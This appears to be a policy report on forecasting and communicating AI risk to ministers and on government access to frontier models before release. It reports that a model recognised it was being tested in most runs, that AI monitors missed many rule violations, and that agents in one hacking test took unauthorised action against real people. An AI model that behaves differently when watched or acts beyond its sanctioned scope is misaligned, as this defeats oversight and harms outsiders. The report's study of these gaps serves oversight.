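Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round Delphi study that ran from September to November 2025, and 214 finished. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no extra precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical precautions, the average estimate was 12%.

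The 95% confidence interval for the first figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average. It doesn't show how closely the experts agreed, and they differed sharply over the chance of a catastrophe. A bigger panel would narrow the interval even if nobody changed their mind, so a minister should also ask for the spread of individual answers. The average may also be too high, because Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and such people may worry more than others. Losses of $100 billion would also call for very different preparations from a million deaths.

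The estimates for biology are lower, but the question was narrower. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a July 2025 study, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% assuming AI had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

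Forecasters were later able to check some of their views against a randomised trial of whether AI improves people's laboratory skills. Their estimates of outbreak risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, generalists with unusually good records, predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts did. This is a good reason to put a few superforecasters on an urgent panel, but it doesn't show that they could replace the specialists. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered it an open question whether superforecasters can judge how much an AI ability would help at a particular step of a cyberattack.

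### AI forecasters and simulated experts

AI systems can produce forecasts in minutes, and on general questions they are now about as accurate as the best people. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares teams of AI forecasters with teams of professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Metaculus's ten professionals beat the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that was not statistically significant. A year earlier the professionals had led by about 20 points. In summer 2026 a team of all 274 AI forecasters trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weak forecasters to a team can make it less accurate.

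The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026, though its human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an older model, GPT-4.5, had largely repeated the prediction-market prices it was shown, with a correlation of 0.994. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. But the objection matters for urgent advice, because there is unlikely to be a market price for what an unreleased model would let criminals do.

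Murray, Quarks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the roles of five security experts and compared its estimates for the ransomware attack with those of the human panel. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and these differences added up, so in some cases the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times as high as the model's. The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the humans' did, perhaps because they all came from the same model. Sometimes they predicted that a more capable AI would help attackers less than a weaker one, although it could do everything the weaker one could.

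Matching a human panel doesn't prove that an estimate is accurate, since nobody yet knows the true values. A simulated panel is still useful for finding gaps when time is short. An institute could run one in an afternoon, compare its reasons with those of the human experts, and ask the experts about any they had not considered. It should not average the five simulated answers with the human ones as if five more people had answered.

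## Stating confidence and checking it afterwards

An estimate helps a minister only if the minister understands it as the advisers meant it. Advisers usually express probabilities in words, and readers disagree widely about what those words mean.

Sherman Kent, one of the founders of the CIA's analytical work, described an early case in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 American intelligence called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind, and was startled when Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

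### The British and American scales

British and American intelligence services now give words such as "likely" fixed probability ranges. The British scale comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for government analysts. The American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as ICD 203.

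| British term | Range | American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely or probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

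The differences could cause misunderstandings between allies. An American analyst can call a 42% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds more worrying. The British scale also has gaps, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 22% has to round it up or down.

Both scales are too coarse at the low end for advice about catastrophes. A British analyst would use "remote chance" for both 4% and one in a million. The difference hardly matters for a brief website failure, but a 4% chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people would justify very expensive precautions, while a one-in-a-million chance would not.

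A scale also does little good if readers don't have it in front of them. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the ICD 203 terms. Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time without help, and 66% of the time when the range followed the phrase in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Letting readers open the full table in a new window, or see the range by pointing at the phrase, made no substantial difference. David Budescu and colleagues had similarly found in 2009 that people reading sentences from climate reports strayed from the official meanings even when they had the guidelines.

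Advisers should put the numbers in the sentence itself, which takes a few seconds. Even with the numbers there, a third of the answers in Wintle's experiment did not match them, so an adviser who briefs a minister in person should also ask what the minister took the estimate to mean.

### Likelihood and confidence in the evidence

Likelihood is the probability that a stated event will happen. Confidence in the evidence describes how well the evidence supports that probability. NORAD's officers had trouble with a similar distinction when "high confidence" referred to their equipment rather than to an attack.

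Suppose advisers estimate a 20% chance that criminals will misuse a model within a month. If the estimate is based on 500 similar releases, another day of work will barely change it, so the minister has no good reason to ask for one. But if the same 20% is based on a guess about a model that nobody outside the company has tested, the minister has a good reason to ask for another day, because one day of testing could move the estimate to 2% or 70%.

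ICD 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader can remember "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" as "high confidence" and "attack". Two sentences are safer: "An attack this week is unlikely (20–45%). Our confidence is low, because we have one source and cannot check it." Giving the reason for the low confidence also lets the minister see what further work might help.

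### Calibration and the Brier score

Advisers who state probabilities can check them later. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated adviser gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them should happen.

Calibration alone is not enough. If one release in five leads to a serious incident, an adviser who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but never tells a minister which releases are dangerous. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell such cases apart:

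Brier score = mean of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. In this invented example, two advisers make four forecasts about the month after a release.

| Event | Happened? | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users find a way around the safeguards | Yes | 90% | 60% |
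| A rival releases an equally capable model | Yes | 70% | 60% |
| The developer restricts access | No | 30% | 40% |
| Criminals use the model in a known attack | Yes | 10% | 40% |

Adviser A scores (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.81) / 4 = 0.25, no better than saying 50% each time. Adviser B scores (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.36) / 4 = 0.21. But if the criminal attack had not happened, A would have scored 0.05 and B 0.16. One event reverses the ranking, so four forecasts can't show who is the better adviser.

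The score also gives advisers a reason to be honest. An adviser who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming certainty.

### What happened when researchers scored intelligence forecasts

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were well calibrated and good at telling what would happen from what wouldn't. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on questions that mattered more for policy. This is understandable, since analysts have more to fear from a bold mistake on an important question, but it weakens their advice on the questions where ministers most need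 it.

These forecasts came from one country's analysts and were mostly on subjects with a long history, such as foreign politics. An AI institute can't assume that its own staff forecast equally well, or that they err in the same direction.

Forecasts are much harder to score if the advisers stated their confidence only in words. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) compared American intelligence reports with a prediction market, where analysts traded on the outcome of events, and found the market more accurate. But they had to ask other analysts to infer what probabilities the reports' writers had meant. Mandel replied a year later that it was too soon to conclude the market was better. The dispute over the inferred probabilities would not have arisen if the writers had recorded their own.

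Precise numbers also contain useful information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to the bands that intelligence services use. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

A more serious objection to scoring is that the events governments fear most are rare. Suppose one adviser gives each new model a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, and another gives it 5%. The chance of 20 releases without a catastrophe is 82% if the first adviser is right and 36% if the second is, so an uneventful record favours the lower estimate only slightly. Worse, an adviser who always says 0% gets a perfect Brier score until a catastrophe happens.

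The objection is correct about catastrophes, but advisers also answer many questions whose answers become known within weeks. An institute could record a probability that the next model will complete a particular simulated attack, that testers will break its safeguards within five days, or that an open-weight model will match it by a certain date. A bad record on these questions would be a strong reason to doubt the same people's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, although a good record would not prove that they can estimate it.

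### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's directors wrote to Burnham to warn him about AI companies using AI to build their next models. The evidence for their warning went beyond the sentence he read out from the letter. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that uses the letter to argue for stricter control of AI, summarises that evidence.

OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directed AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days of work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development, up from under 1% in February. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used internal company data to estimate that AI's contribution to research had made models improve about twice as fast.

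About 30,000 agents worked at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people read about 50 of those. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. When checking another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of the known rule violations, and 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning.

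Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the directors also cited AISI's estimates of how fast AI is improving at hacking.

This is good evidence that AI does a growing share of AI research and that the checks on it have large gaps. It is weaker evidence for the directors' conclusion, which compares how fast AI's abilities grow with how fast people get better at overseeing them. The figures on research show change over time, but most of the figures on oversight describe a single moment, so they can't show whether oversight is catching up or falling behind.

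The conclusion also mixes likelihood with confidence. When de Zoete and Burnikell called themselves "highly uncertain", they might have meant that the chance was near 50%, or that they had too little evidence to give any figure. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter's date, supports the second reading because it mentions reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up. A minister should be able to tell which they meant without reading a second document.

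### How Burnham used it

Burnham presented the letter to the Commons Liaison Committee the next day. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham read out two passages, both containing the words "highly uncertain". Between them he said that the prospect of AI building more capable AI without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript this is his own comment, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed it to the letter.

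His prepared statement left out most of the uncertainty. The Prime Minister's Office quoted him as saying that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". ABC News used "at" rather than "approaching" in its headline, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Burnham did read the caveat aloud, and he published the letter the same afternoon so anyone could check it. He also called for developers to report incidents quickly and for independent experts to check how they manage risks, which would be worthwhile whether the chance of losing control was 5% or 50%. If he had considered asking companies to stop training new models, the difference between those figures would have mattered a great deal, and the directors' sentence would not have helped him.

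### A version that someone could score

A forecast that people can check later needs a defined event, a date and a probability. Advisers should add their confidence in the evidence and the signs that would change their minds. The right-hand column below is an invented example based on AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor.

| Part | The sentence Burnham read out | A version that someone could score |
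|---|---|---|
| Event | Abilities advance faster than oversight | The best available AI monitor misses over 30% of the newest model's known rule violations in AISI's test |
| Date | "On the current course" | By 30 June 2027 |
| Likelihood | "Could" | 35% |
| Confidence | "Highly uncertain" | Low, because the starting figure of 19% comes from one monitor |
| What would change it | Not given | Up to 60% if the next model gets 25% of its violations past the monitor; down to 15% if a new method catches 95% |

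The advisers would also have to say in advance who runs the test and which violations count, because otherwise both sides could claim to have been right.

The event in the right-hand column is much narrower than the one that worried the directors. Monitors could improve while people lose control in some other way. The directors could therefore add questions, such as whether AI will lead more than half of Anthropic's research by the same date. If AI takes over most of the research while monitors get worse, the original warning will look much stronger. If the reverse happens, the directors should say that they are less worried.

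A forecast needs more than a number and a deadline to be useful. In the autumn of 2026, MPs asked Burnham about a warning from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports it as a greater than 10% chance that AI could threaten the human species within ten years. A minister learns more about likelihood from that figure than from the word "could" alone. But "greater than 10%" has no upper limit, ten years is too long to wait to find out whether the forecast was right, and nobody could check it if humans went extinct. A useful version would also state what Hubinger expects to see in the next six months if the risk is real.

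Companies would also need to make clearer claims. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured claims about safety that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute. An institute that wants to set good questions needs to get companies to commit to definite answers.

### The case for leaving numbers out

Advisers have reasonable grounds for not putting numbers on their confidence. One is that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, intelligence officers gave Barack Obama estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the house they were watching, ranging from about 40% to 95%. Obama later complained, in Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012), about "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". The officers had much the same evidence, so their estimates differed mostly because of how far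 each officer trusted it.

Having to put numbers on their own estimates can also make people more overconfident. Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser found this in survey experiments with national security professionals, reported in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). The effect was strongest among those who were least accurate.

AI adds a further difficulty because advisers have few past cases to learn from. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and struggle to put limits on the risk even a few months ahead. People also repeat numbers without their caveats, as they did in 2009 with the figure of 65,000 swine flu deaths. Burnham gave the Liaison Committee another example when he said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the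 previous six months combined. Without the totals, or a definition of "AI-assisted", nobody can tell how much of the rise came from more attacks and how much from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

But if the adviser leaves out the number, each reader guesses one instead, as Kent's colleagues did. The experiments by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser also support giving decision-makers numbers. Participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to back risky actions and more interested in gathering further information, the opposite of what critics of numbers fear.

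The better answer to most of these worries is a range with a reason, such as "10% to 40%, mainly because we don't know whether the safeguards will hold". Advisers who fear the headlines can give the range privately, as long as they keep a dated record of it. When they can't define the event, they should leave numbers out and instead say what evidence is missing, as AISI's directors did about current safety techniques.

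### Revising an estimate in the open

AISI has publicly revised its estimate of one trend, the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete on their own. It measures length by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and it published the figure in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* the following month. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted.

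AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. The institute estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models. If the length doubles every d months, then after t months:

new length = old length × 2^(t/d)

A few months' difference in d changes the result considerably. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the length was 16 minutes, and the table shows how it would grow in a year.

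| Doubling time | Growth in a year | From 16 minutes to |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 94 minutes |
| 4 months | 8 times | 128 minutes |

The estimate in the last row changed when others repeated it. In April 2026, the British government wrote to business leaders about AI and cyberattacks. techUK's summary of that letter, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, describes the "capabilities" of frontier models as doubling every four months. AISI had measured only one kind of ability, under set conditions, and its estimate of 4.7 months is closer to five than to four.

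AISI did several things well. It kept the old figure next to the new one, so readers could see how much its estimate had changed. It also gave reasons to doubt the estimate. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and for most tasks the institute used experts' estimates instead of measured times. It limited how much computing each model could use per task, which kept results comparable over time but understated what the models can do. It also compared its estimate with METR's figure of 4.2 months for software tasks, a useful check because METR uses different tasks.

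AISI then tested whether the estimate depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range understates the total uncertainty because it covers only one source of error. All the versions use the same tasks, and the next two models still beat the trend.

Those models had nearly reached the limit of the test. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so AISI could say that its ability was high but not how high. Later, a newer version of the same model solved a simulated network attack that no model had solved before. An estimate can go out of date without a new product launch, so advisers should state which version they tested.

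AISI warned that its curve was "not a future prediction", but a minister who hears that abilities double every 4.7 months will naturally use the figure to plan. As a forecast, it would have underestimated the pace of progress, as would the earlier eight-month figure. Two misses are limited evidence, but both were in the same direction, so AISI should widen its next range at the fast end.

AISI left open whether the two models marked a new, faster trend or a single jump. By December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). AISI could make its next revision easier to judge by publishing beforehand which result from the next model would count as a faster trend, and how likely it thinks that result is.

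## What advisers are allowed to see before an AI release

AISI could measure how fast models were getting better at hacking only because developers let it run the models. Before a release, the developer decides which version of a model testers get, when they get it and what else they learn about it. American and British testers need the developer's consent for all of this. The European Union has legal powers to demand access, but they suit a long investigation better than a question about next week's launch.

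### Five kinds of access

| What the institute gets | Question it helps answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | What can an ordinary customer get the model to do? | What the model could do if it stopped refusing |
| A version with the safeguards reduced or removed | How much could the model help an attacker? | How hard the safeguards are to get past |
| The developer's internal test results | What has the developer already found, including in earlier versions? | Whether the developer tested for the right things |
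| The weights | What could someone do after retraining the model? | How well the developer's filters protect the hosted product |
| Staff time | Why does a result look odd, and what has changed since the last version? | Anything the staff don't know or may not discuss |

Testers usually need access to more than one version of a model. Suppose a version without safeguards completes 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and the launch version completes 2%. Testers who had only the launch version might conclude that the model was bad at hacking. With both figures, they can tell a minister that the safeguards account for nearly all of the difference, and that the danger depends on how long they hold. Developers don't always supply the version without safeguards, so any result needs a note of which version the testers had.

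A company's internal results save advisers time and cover matters that outsiders can't observe. The November letter from AISI's directors relied on such figures, including the share of Anthropic's research that AI led. But companies choose the tests and have an interest in the results, so an institute should rerun a few of the tests itself.

Testers who have a model's weights can retrain it, study its internal workings and run it on government computers, where the company can't see their questions. Running it there is useful when the questions are secret. However, each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft, so an institute shouldn't ask for them unless it needs them.

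Time with the developer's staff is easy to overlook, but it may be what advisers need most when they have only hours. At Three Mile Island, asking where a radiation reading came from would have removed the main reason for recommending an evacuation. A tester who finds a strange result the night before a launch needs to be able to call an engineer who can explain it.

### The American agreements

On 5 May 2026 CAISSI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers it partners with to five. A spokesperson said its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which date from 2024, were continuing on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

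The agreements cover tests before and after release, and they allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can take part. NIST's total of more than 40 evaluations includes both kinds of test, so it doesn't show how often the government saw a model before release. Some of the evaluated models were unreleased, and a law that applied only when a company released a model might never have given testers access to them.

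The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and that other frontier developers had no such agreement.

### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump gave the security agencies a larger role on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. Its text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order sets up a process with four steps:

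1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and a threshold on it.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
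4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defences.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order specifically rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

The 30-day maximum was a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A developer that offers only three days is still within the terms. The period ends when the chosen partners get the model, so testers have extra time before the widest release if the public has to wait longer.

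The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would stay below the threshold, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements to test it. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although its parent body, NIST, has a consulting role.

If such a benchmark were published, developers could train a model to do well or badly on it, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. But secrecy means that fewer people can find mistakes in the benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes adding independent assessors.

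The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for developers. The White House announced that it had met the deadline but refused to disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). A coalition of groups from the left and right then asked for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) added that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. When the Federation of American Scientists analysed the process a month later, the threshold was still classified and there were no established criteria for trusted partners.

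The secrecy makes it harder to advise on a release. If the government raises no objection to a new model, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA found it harmless, judged it below the threshold or never saw it. A small developer that hasn't read the framework also can't prepare for a review, so its first review will probably take longer.

On 29 September Trump published a further voluntary accord. It includes independent audits, and Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft is not on the list, although it has a testing agreement with CAISSI. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five developers with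 testing agreements in May. A minister or official who hears that "the companies have agreed to testing" should therefore ask which companies have agreed and what tests they have agreed to.

### Britain loses access and regains it

AISI has had trouble getting access to models from the start. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models for testing. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that by the following May, the Commons science committee had found that the institute could not get access to some of them. According to Wired-Gov, Greg Clark, then the committee's chair, wanted the next government to name the developers that refused. Naming them would be quick and need no new law, but it would work only on companies that care about bad publicity.

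In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had "declined" to submit the model, which made this look like the company's own choice.

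Another explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before AISI did. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report and a British official's confirmation of it. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

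Testing in sequence can leave the second institute with no time. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to give it to trusted partners on 31 March. If both institutes test it at the same time, each has up to 30 days. If the US institute goes first and uses all 30, AISI starts testing on the same day the partners get the model and can't advise ministers before that release.

The American reasoning is understandable, since sharing a model with more people makes a leak more likely. But British networks use much of the same software as American ones. If a model can break into that software, an American head start leaves Britain exposed for longer. The US also loses an early second opinion from AISI, whose budget is about eight times the $10 million a year that CAISSI receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

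The US government then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with AISI before release (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

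Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already withheld by 9 September, 32 days before the reversal became public. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so it had access to a current model, but that alone doesn't establish that it got the model before customers did.

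### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission legal powers over developers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and other information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The developer must then provide access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, and this access can include the source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever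 is higher.

Article 90 lets a panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its reasons, and the Commission can then decide whether to use its powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf. The panel can therefore raise a problem before an official asks about it, as SPI-M-O's modellers sometimes did in the pandemic.

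The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines are very new, since the Act set their start date as 2 August 2026.

These powers are stronger than anything AISI or CAISI has, but they aren't designed for speed. The AI Office has to consult a board of member states before an evaluation, and a formal request has to state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline for the developer. The Act also doesn't require companies to wait for the AI Office's approval before launching a model. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model later, but it can't recall weights that have already been released openly.

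### Should the law guarantee access?

Five days before the news about Mythos 5.1, Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, asked Narayan in the letter published by the House of Commons whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Another committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has since concluded that they are not. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten critical gaps in Britain's framework and calls on the government to close them all. The committee objects that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

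Another argument for a law is that companies can choose which models to withhold. If they hold back the ones most likely to produce alarming results, AISI's findings will make frontier models look safer than they are, and ministers won't know what is missing.

The case for voluntary terms is that they let testers start earlier and see more, as CAISSI's work on unreleased models suggests. A company under a legal duty might hand over only what the law required, as late as the law allowed. NIST also says its agreements are flexible enough to change as AI does. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the American framework to work more closely with security agencies and to face closer questioning about training data and their own test results.

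The American experience is weak evidence for Britain, though, because the US government can do much more than ask companies to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. This power gives companies reasons to be generous to the US government that don't apply to AISI.

A British law also probably would not have helped in September. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a law about models on sale in Britain would not have covered it. A law covering every model from any company that does business in Britain would have forced Anthropic to choose between a British legal duty and a White House request. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are based in the US and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A law would be more useful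 against a company that refuses access for its own reasons.

Some kinds of access are also easier to require than others. Parliament could require companies to give testers the launch version, a version without safeguards and the internal test results at least ten working days before a release, but it can't make an engineer mention the result that worried them most. A sensible compromise is to require by law what testers can't do without, and to leave earlier versions and staff time to voluntary agreements. The law would have to specify which version testers get, because otherwise a company could meet a duty to provide "access" by giving them an ordinary customer account.

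The main risk of this compromise is that companies will give only the minimum. The EU could soon provide evidence of how serious that risk is, because many of the same companies now deal with both the AI Office, which has legal powers, and AISI, which relies on their consent. If both bodies recorded which version of each model they received and when, governments could compare the access each one got. If AISI consistently got more access, and sooner, the case for voluntary terms would be much stronger.

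## Testing a frontier model in days

An institute that gets a model before its release may have less than a week to test it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model the following week. AISI had already spent five months building the simulated company network it used for the test.

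Publication dates are a less reliable guide to how long testers had. AISI published findings about a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 26 November 2025, two days after the launch, but its testers must have started before the launch.

### From the question to the note

A short evaluation has eight steps, and an institute can prepare part of nearly every one.

| Step | Before the model arrives | During the test |
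|---|---|---|
| Question | List the decisions officials may face | Choose the one they face now |
| Test version | Write a standard request to developers | Check which version arrived |
| Tasks | Build them and try them on older models | Fix what breaks |
| Human baseline | Time skilled people on the same tasks | Nothing |
| Best performance | Write the software and general instructions | Adapt both to the new model |
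| Runs | Reserve computers, set rules for stopping | Wait for the runs to finish |
| Transcripts | Prepare search tools and a list of known tricks | Read them |
| Note to officials | Agree on a template | Write it and have a second tester check it |

In four days, testers can find out whether a model can take over a small company network without human help for less than $1,000, but not the broader question of whether it is dangerous. They should agree with officials beforehand which result would change the advice, because it's tempting to decide what counts as alarming after seeing the scores.

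The testers then record which version they have, whether its safeguards are on, and whether the developer will change it before launch. The safeguards make a large difference. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help.

AISI uses two kinds of hacking task. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text, the "flag". In a cyber range, which is a simulated network, the model has to link many steps into one attack. Both kinds have to be hard enough that the best models sometimes fail. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. On AISI's hardest range, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none, so a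 minister who saw only Irregular's scores would have wrongly thought the models nearly equal.

Testers also need to isolate the tasks from the outside world, even when time is short. During one AISI hacking test in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and the institute has since changed its security.

Officials can use a human baseline to interpret a model's score. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to work out how a program functioned, a task that could take an expert about 12 hours. An institute can't get such a comparison at the last minute, because it would have to find an expert and wait for them to finish the task.

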